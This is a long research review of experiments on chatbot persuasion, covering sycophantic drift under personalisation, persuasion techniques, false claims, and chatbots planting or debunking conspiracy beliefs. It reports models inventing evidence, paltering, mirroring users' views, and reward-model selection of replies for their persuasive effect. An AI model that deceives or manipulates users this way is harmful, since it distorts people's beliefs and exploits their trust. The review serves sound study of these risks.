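Personalisation could make agreement easier, since a model that has stored a user's views can match them without being asked. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that researchers from MIT and Penn State found that personalisation often made models more agreeable, or more likely to mirror the user's point of view, over long conversations. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate, and found that personalisation's effect on a model's independence depended on the model's role.

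*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) measured people, whereas the studies above measured models. For five days, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a chatbot. The chatbot had no information about participants in one group. For a second group, it received summaries of each participant's previous conversations, and for a third, it received a profile of each participant that another model had written from a long questionnaire.

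Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or regret more of what they had shared. It also didn't make them more gullible on the study's main test, in which they listed unusual uses for a household object and the researchers counted how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions they accepted. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 SD. Memory can't explain this result, because the chatbots had no earlier sessions to draw on. The researchers suspect it was caused by the instructions that told the personalised chatbots how to tailor their answers.

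Memory seemed to matter in other ways too. People disclosed more about themselves as the days went on, and disclosures rose faster when the chatbot had memory. These disclosures give a personalised chatbot more to adapt to. People also accepted more plausible suggestions from the chatbot with memory, though this result was exploratory.

Most of the changes occurred in all three groups. Each day, people felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and were readier to act on its advice. After five days, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the daily changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every group used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of using one from that of answering the same questions five days in a row. The study measured how receptive people became to advice,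 not their political or factual beliefs. Greater receptiveness could leave them more open to manipulation if the advice were bad.

When people argue with a chatbot, the chatbot's position can change as well as theirs. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) tracked both changes in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They gave each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement written by a model, while others debated an opinionated chatbot, which in some cases had access to information about them.

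People's opinions barely changed. The chatbot's stated position shifted considerably more, towards the user's. Personalisation increased both shifts. Positions were most likely to change in exchanges where participants told personal stories.

An experiment that measured only people's attitudes would have found almost no effect here. But someone whose chatbot starts by opposing them and ends up largely agreeing has met less opposition than its first reply suggested. They may also take the shift as a sign that their argument was good, when the model may only have been accommodating them. With an average of 89 people per group and about five per topic, the study was too small to show precisely how much personalisation adds to this shift, or on which topics the chatbot gives way most.

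## Experiments in which a chatbot argues for a position

The chatbot in Jiang and colleagues' study argued against people's opinions and barely changed them. In much larger experiments, chatbots instructed to persuade have often moved people's opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in under 15 minutes. Different control groups may explain part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues' control group also read a statement that opposed their view and could look the topic up on the web, whereas most of the larger experiments compare persuasion with no persuasion.

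### The standard design

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "The minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour", often on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software randomly assigns each person to a persuasive chatbot or a control group. The control group might chat about recycling with an ordinary chatbot or watch an unrelated video.
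3. A system prompt tells the persuasive chatbot which side to take, and sometimes how to argue. The conversation typically runs for six or seven exchanges.
4. Participants rate the statement again.
5. Researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, usually adjusting for where people started.

Suppose the average rating falls from 60 to 48 among people whose chatbot argued against the rise, and from 60 to 58 in the control group. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two falls, which is 10 points. Without a control group, the researchers would have attributed the full 12-point fall to the chatbot.

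A ten-point change on this scale is an average, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Chen and colleagues count people, so their effect of about 14 points means that about 14 more people in every hundred opposed raising the minimum wage.

Random assignment makes these experiments strong evidence that the conversation changed participants' views. But participants are paid to take part, so the experiments measure the effect on people who are already listening. The effect was far smaller in the eight-week covert study, where the topic had to come up on its own.

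### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK participants, 19 models and 707 positions on political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user, to see which most affected persuasion. On average, the persuasive set-ups moved people's views by 9.4 points.

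Larger models were modestly more persuasive. When the researchers gave open models of many sizes the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added 1.8 points to its persuasiveness. Developers' own post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that the trend across all models implied for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

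Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most successful method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for open models, but only 0.6 points for commercial ones. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

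In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. However, their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that small open models alone would be enough.

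The chatbot's instructions mattered about as much as the reward model. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, or 27% more. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction. These were moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out their personal experiences.

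Giving chatbots information about the user made them only very slightly more persuasive. Some chatbots received people's initial ratings and the reasons people gave for them. In other conditions, the researchers also trained models on details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

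Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but the larger experiments found one. GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9 in conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, which is hard to explain if participants had simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed.

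### Voters and candidates

People's attitudes to a policy may be easier to change than their choice between two famous politicians. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less.

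In the US, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump already, which would leave a chatbot less to add. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports an effect of nearly 15 points among sceptics of a US ballot measure, which fits this explanation.

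Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so they changed their ratings despite having reason to be on their guard. But that knowledge also means the experiment can't show what would happen in a real campaign, where many people would close the chat window.

### How far facts explain the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues think chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. Among the eight strategies they tested, those that produced more checkable claims also changed more minds, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models that the developers had post-trained. Lin and colleagues likewise found that arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality, and that chatbots became less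 persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts.

Chen and colleagues doubt that this holds for every model. They tried Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt, word for word, on newer models. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and also raised Grok 4's, but it cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also object to Lin and colleagues' ban on facts, because it may make a chatbot worse at arguing in general.

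Chen and colleagues then had a model score 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers didn't change people's minds more. The best predictor of attitude change was whether the chatbot urged the user to do something, such as call a state representative. This is weak evidence that calls to action persuade, since a chatbot may be more likely to urge action once the user has started to agree.

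The two sets of results are compatible if recent models already use plenty of facts without being asked. Telling them to use more might then mainly leave less room for other effective techniques, such as GPT-5's calls to action. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, using a model with web search whose ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of them accurate. But several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

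| Change to the chatbot | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.5 points higher | 12.5 points lower |
| Information prompt, with the newer GPT-4o | Higher | 62%, against 78% with other prompts |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 points higher | 2.2 points lower |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | No significant change | 4.9 points higher |

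The most persuasive combination of settings produced an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average set-up produced 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive set-up, compared with about one with the average set-up.

A chatbot that has to keep supplying evidence for one side may run out of good evidence and start making false claims. David Rand, who co-wrote both the Science and Nature papers, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

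Chatbots may also make more errors when arguing for one side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia. In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that this can happen even when a model has explicit instructions to be truthful. If so, an operator who tried to be fair by giving both sides the same chatbot and the same rules could still spread more falsehoods for one side.

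### Chatbots against human persuaders

Earlier research suggested that chatbots were about as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results varied considerably between studies. The researchers tried to explain this variation by the model, the topic and whether there was a conversation, but 12 results are too few to separate these factors, and they warn that their analysis may overfit.

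Their search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger opponents, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The three experiments on political attitudes gave these results:

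| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching led them to make more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the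 AI's average.

Speed explains most of this lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is better evidence that information matters than the earlier correlations, because the researchers changed the AI's output themselves. But the limit also made replies shorter and slower, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

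Chatbots' speed also helps explain why the new results differ from the meta-analysis. Seven of the 12 comparisons in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis used single written messages, where speed is no advantage. The human persuaders in the newer experiments couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. A campaign volunteer with prepared answers might do better, and so might someone speaking face to face or talking to a friend.

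When 2,782 participants rated the same issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. One conversation with an AI left a small lasting change, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would add up to a large one.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign adverts. Four chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges, while a video advert raised it by 13.5. However, the advert lasted no more than a minute, and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. The comparison also does not account for the difficulty campaigns have in getting strangers to talk to their chatbots.

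In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had newer models argue against whatever people already believed. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7% of people to its side, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5, 13.6% for Gemini 3 and 10.7% for Grok 4. Each figure has a standard error of 1.4 points, so Claude clearly did better than Grok, but its lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance. Developers have since replaced all four models. The chatbots almost never refused. In the one refusal the researchers mention, Claude discussed both sides instead of trying to persuade the person.

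### Signing petitions and giving money

People who change their opinion may not act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant gave their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

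The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model mix all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points. These included stirring up moral outrage, getting people to make small commitments first, and asking them to imagine regretting that they hadn't signed.

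Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, and warn that research on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is reasonable, but the correlation is very imprecise: in the second experiment it was 0.18 across eight strategies, which is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. Another reason to treat attitudes and behaviour separately is that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A chatbot can therefore affect politics without changing anyone's mind, by getting existing supporters to act.

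The comparison with human experts also included a test with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

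Both actions required little effort or money. Few people would vote differently or give £500 as readily as they would sign a petition or give away 20 pence of a bonus they had just received.

### Slant that users didn't ask for

In the experiments described so far, the chatbot's only purpose was to persuade, but a system can also favour one side while helping with something else. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text for one side. Their posts moved towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

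Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, extended this to other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had been influenced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. Suggestions shown while people wrote influenced them more than similar points given as text to read, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the effect. People who accept a suggestion may come to feel that the argument is their own.

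In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans form opinions on political topics and divide a city budget with the help of a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. People given a biased chatbot moved towards its side, even when it was the opposite of their own. Those who knew more about AI moved slightly less.

The researchers deliberately built in the slant in all three studies, so the results show what a biased product could do. Audits are a better guide to how biased ordinary products are. Still, the studies suggest that a model's slant can matter even when the user doesn't seek out political advice or start a political conversation.

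### When information becomes manipulation

Writing assistants that change people's opinions without their noticing nearly fit the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Chatbots that argue for a position are harder to classify because they persuade largely by giving people information, and changing minds with good evidence is legitimate.

If a chatbot makes 22 claims and seven are false, a person who changes their mind partly because of a made-up study among them has been misled, even if a real study would still have had the same effect. A defender could argue that the falsehoods aren't what persuades people, since true claims seem to work just as well. That defence has some force if manipulation means influence that depends on deception.

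Users also can't be expected to filter out the errors. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Michael Klenk defines manipulation as indifference to giving people real reasons, so by his account a model can manipulate people even if it isn't trying to deceive them. The reward model fits that account well, because it picks replies by their predicted effect on belief, whether or not the replies are true. An operator who knows that a setting makes 30% of claims false and uses it anyway is also responsible for knowingly spreading false claims.

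Even accurate claims could be manipulative if people are persuaded by how many there are. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive: each claim may add some weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with good reasoning, but the third would exploit a weakness in it. The experiments can't show which explanation is right. The follow-up gives some evidence against the third, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

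### Whether a strong opposing case widens exposure

A chatbot that argues against someone's view can expose them to a wider range of views even if it fails to persuade them. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the typical participant received 757 words of argument for the side they had rejected. Someone who had only heard that a $15 minimum wage lifts people out of poverty might learn for the first time why a small shop could struggle to pay it.

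How much an argument widens a person's exposure to other views depends on what they already knew. A committed supporter who has heard the shopkeeper's argument many times gains little from hearing it again. Someone with no opinion who hears only the case against the rise has met one more position, but may now think it is the only serious one. A false statistic adds to the claims a person has seen but doesn't help them understand the other side.

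In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle argues that democratic persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A single persuasive chatbot doesn't provide that, but two chatbots told to argue opposite sides might come closer if both were accurate. If one company's chatbot argued for the same side with everyone, opinions across the population could become more alike.

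These experiments mostly measure how much people's views changed. Researchers could better test exposure to different views by asking people, before and after the conversation, to explain the strongest case for each side, and counting only accurate arguments.

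## Experiments on correcting and planting false beliefs

When a chatbot changes someone's opinion of the minimum wage, it is often impossible to say whether the new opinion is closer to the truth. This is easier to judge with conspiracy theories, because most of the popular ones are false. Researchers have used them to test whether a chatbot can undo the effects of misleading content, and whether it can plant a false belief just as easily.

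### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain why they believed it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the rating and explanation and instructed it to persuade the person that the theory was false. The model could then address the evidence that had convinced that person, which the writer of an article would have to guess. The conversation lasted three rounds. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

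Belief in the theory fell by about 20% in relative terms, so someone who started at 80 would typically end up near 64. The effect lasted at least two months and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered fell too. The result suggests that earlier corrections failed partly because their evidence was too general. This challenges an influential explanation that conspiracy theories persist because they meet psychological needs, which would make evidence largely irrelevant. The chatbot didn't need to mislead people to persuade them. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

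The journal Science, which had published the study, later issued an expression of concern about its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the analysis didn't apply the screening rules as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told Science that fixing these problems left the results much the same, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* also reports. The corrected data from Costello, Pennycook and Rand came out in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20%.

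Later trials also support the finding:

- Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 US adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief in it, even though such theories are centuries old and often tied to people's identities.
- ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. The result held even when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had not changed their mind, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.
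- Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging. This is a harder test, because a model may have learned nothing about a recent event in training and there may be few reliable reports for it to draw on.

These trials come from overlapping teams, so a replication by unconnected researchers would add more than another by the same group.

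In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand also tested which parts of the conversation matter. When the chatbot supplied relevant facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the original instructions. When participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably different from the original result either. Both variants, and a third with replies about half as long, very probably kept at least half of the original effect. The researchers couldn't say the same of a chatbot that gave no facts, and they conclude that evidence is a key cause of the change in belief.

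Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with a chatbot that disagreed with participants reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD. Their own openly persuasive conversation about basic income had a somewhat smaller effect, 0.36 SD. Neither the trials nor the basic income experiment can show how many people would choose to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them.

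### The same method in reverse

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part, which left room for their belief to rise or fall. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The median conversation lasted between five and six minutes in the first three experiments and nearly ten in the fourth.

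In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The first used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, but with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
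|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When it was allowed to lie, the chatbot was about as good at planting a belief as at removing one. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the model without safeguards, according to an automated check called the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation.

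Before talking to the standard model, one participant was 49% confident that the government was spreading "chemtrails" to control behaviour. The model supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It then fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

The experiments had no group that talked about something unrelated, because the beliefs of such groups had barely changed in earlier studies. The gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups in the first experiment doesn't depend on the assumption that this would have been true here too, but the apparent symmetry between the two chatbots' effects does. If simply writing about a theory and thinking it over lowers belief by 2 points, the promoting chatbot would have raised belief by 15.6 points and the debunking one would have lowered it by 10.1.

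People also changed in different ways, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promotion more often produced small shifts, and seems to have convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs.

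These effects look much larger than those of the earlier trials when measured in standard deviations (SD). The 12.1-point fall was 1.06 SD, while the 11.6-point fall in *Just the Facts* was 0.57 SD. This is mostly because only people who were unsure could take part here, so their starting beliefs varied less, with an SD of about 11 points instead of about 20.

### Trust in the chatbot that misled them

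In the first experiment, participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking chatbot's, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it took seriously a theory they already found half-plausible. They rated the two chatbots about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking.

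The second experiment gave similar ratings, though its difference in trust was only marginally significant. However, the debunking chatbot got the better ratings in a combined analysis of all four experiments, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict. The safer conclusion is therefore that people failed to penalise the misleading chatbot, not that they preferred it.

People who said they trusted AI changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political identification, age and religiosity did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed. The smaller change among frequent users fits Conlon and Schwardmann's view that people learn from experience to discount what a chatbot tells them, but frequent users may also differ from other people in many other ways.

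### Correcting the false claims

Because it would be unethical to leave participants misled, those who had talked to a promoting chatbot were told that it might have used false information. They then talked to a new chatbot, which was given the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard model, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

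The conditions for a correction were close to ideal. It came within minutes, from a chatbot that had an exact record of the first one's claims and instructions. Someone misled by a real product would probably have no such record, and might not see a correction for months, if ever.

The fourth experiment tested whether any chatbot that speaks last and casts doubt on the previous one will reverse its effect. The researchers gave the same kind of corrective conversation to people whose first chatbot had argued against the theory, and their belief in it stayed down. So the corrections don't just undo whatever the previous chatbot did.

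### An instruction to tell the truth

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of promotion from 11.9 points to 4.55 and left debunking about as effective as before. The instruction worked in two ways. In nearly 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been in the second experiment.

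The paper attributes the improvement largely to the conversations that changed sides, but its figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. An effect of 64% would be a rise of about 7.6 points, so weaker arguments account for roughly 4 of the 7.3 points that the instruction removed, and the changes of side for roughly 3.

The researchers added the truth instruction and removed the permission to invent evidence at the same time, so the experiment compares the instructed chatbot with one that had explicit permission to lie. It doesn't show how much the instruction would add to an ordinary system prompt. An operator who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory could also leave the instruction out. The instruction is more useful to a developer, who can train a model to follow it whatever the operator asks.

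### Newer models

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models with their normal safeguards, again with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

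When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. People assigned to be misled by it came to believe the theory less. The other three models mostly complied, and they also lowered belief by between 17 and 25 points when debunking.

Claude raised belief the most, and its share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini. A comparison of four models is only suggestive, but this result fits the earlier finding that lies are not inherently more persuasive than true statements, even though instructing a model to persuade can make it less accurate.

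All four models have successors, so the table is a poor guide to which company's chatbot is safest now. It does show that a capable model can resist this kind of instruction, but that ordinary safeguards in early 2026 often failed to make models resist.

### What people would post

Someone can believe a theory a little more without telling anyone about it, so the fourth experiment had participants write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rate how likely they would be to share each one.

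After a debunking conversation, the share of people who would probably post something supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post something against it rose by 22.2 points. After a conversation promoting the theory, the share who would post in support rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither of which was statistically significant, and hardly changed with Gemini. Among conversations in which the models followed their instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect on posts as promotion did.

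The gap was just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved towards the chatbot's side, so it doesn't simply reflect changes in belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, a campaign to plant beliefs would change private opinion more than public posts, and researchers who looked only at social media might miss it. For ethical reasons nobody published anything, so the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

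### Whether truth has an advantage

If chatbots make arguments almost effortless to produce, true claims could plausibly win out more often. People respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and there is usually more good evidence for a true claim than for a false one.

The first two experiments count against this argument as it applies to single conversations. The argument depends on people being able to tell good evidence from bad, but an invented statistic looks the same as a real one, and few people check. Costello and colleagues call the process "truth-blind from the receiver's side". *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result on factual questions. In its final conversations, about questions people had been unsure of, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% while their accuracy went from 50% to 47%. The assistants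 were at least as persuasive when arguing for false answers as for true ones.

Accurate views did better once claims were checked. A chatbot that looked for false claims found many to rebut after a conversation promoting a false belief, but little that would undo a conversation debunking one. People also seemed to apply a stricter standard before posting. A weaker version of the hope may therefore hold, in which accurate views gain ground over time because they survive scrutiny. That would depend on people meeting a second source, which is less likely if they take one chatbot's answer as final.

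Accuracy checks also have a limit, because a chatbot can mislead with true statements, which researchers call paltering. A chatbot could truthfully tell someone who is unsure about chemtrails that the US Army once secretly sprayed bacteria over San Francisco and that some governments pay aircraft crews to seed clouds. If it leaves out that the white lines behind aircraft are ordinary condensation, the person may come away more convinced that chemtrails are real.

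Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, worked in these experiments. Among conversations in which the model promoted a false belief, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points with the first model, 11.5 with the second and 5.1 with the third. Someone fact-checking such a conversation line by line might find nothing to flag. Similarly, in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, selected truths misled warned users more than inventions did. An instruction against paltering would have to cover the overall impression as well as each claim, and GPT-5.2's behaviour apparently reflected both.

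An automated check classed 91% of these theories as false, 2% as true, and the rest as somewhere in between. A chatbot trained to argue against everything that resembles a conspiracy theory would therefore sometimes talk people out of a correct suspicion.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Few people will ever talk to a chatbot designed to debunk their beliefs, but many more ask an ordinary one whether something they have read is true. In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who researched political topics with chatbots got better at telling true statements from false ones. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Schmitt and colleagues in which AI support brought paid online workers close to journalists' accuracy at fact-checking, especially when it included written explanations.

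AI explanations help people tell true claims from false ones only if the explanations are accurate. Wu and colleagues also describe research by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones, increasing belief in false claims and reducing belief in true ones.

Even an honest chatbot can do some of this damage when it is mistaken. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI would get them wrong, and let them decline to answer. People with access to the AI's advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made them more cautious, but they still declined far less often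 than people without AI.

These results don't conflict with the UK trial. Suppose someone can correctly judge 70 out of 100 headlines alone, and a chatbot gets 95 right. If they always follow the chatbot, they gain 25 correct answers. But they will also be wrong on all five headlines it misjudges, including any they would otherwise have judged correctly or kept an open mind about. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately studied only questions like those five, so their experiments show how people respond to bad advice, not how often they get it.

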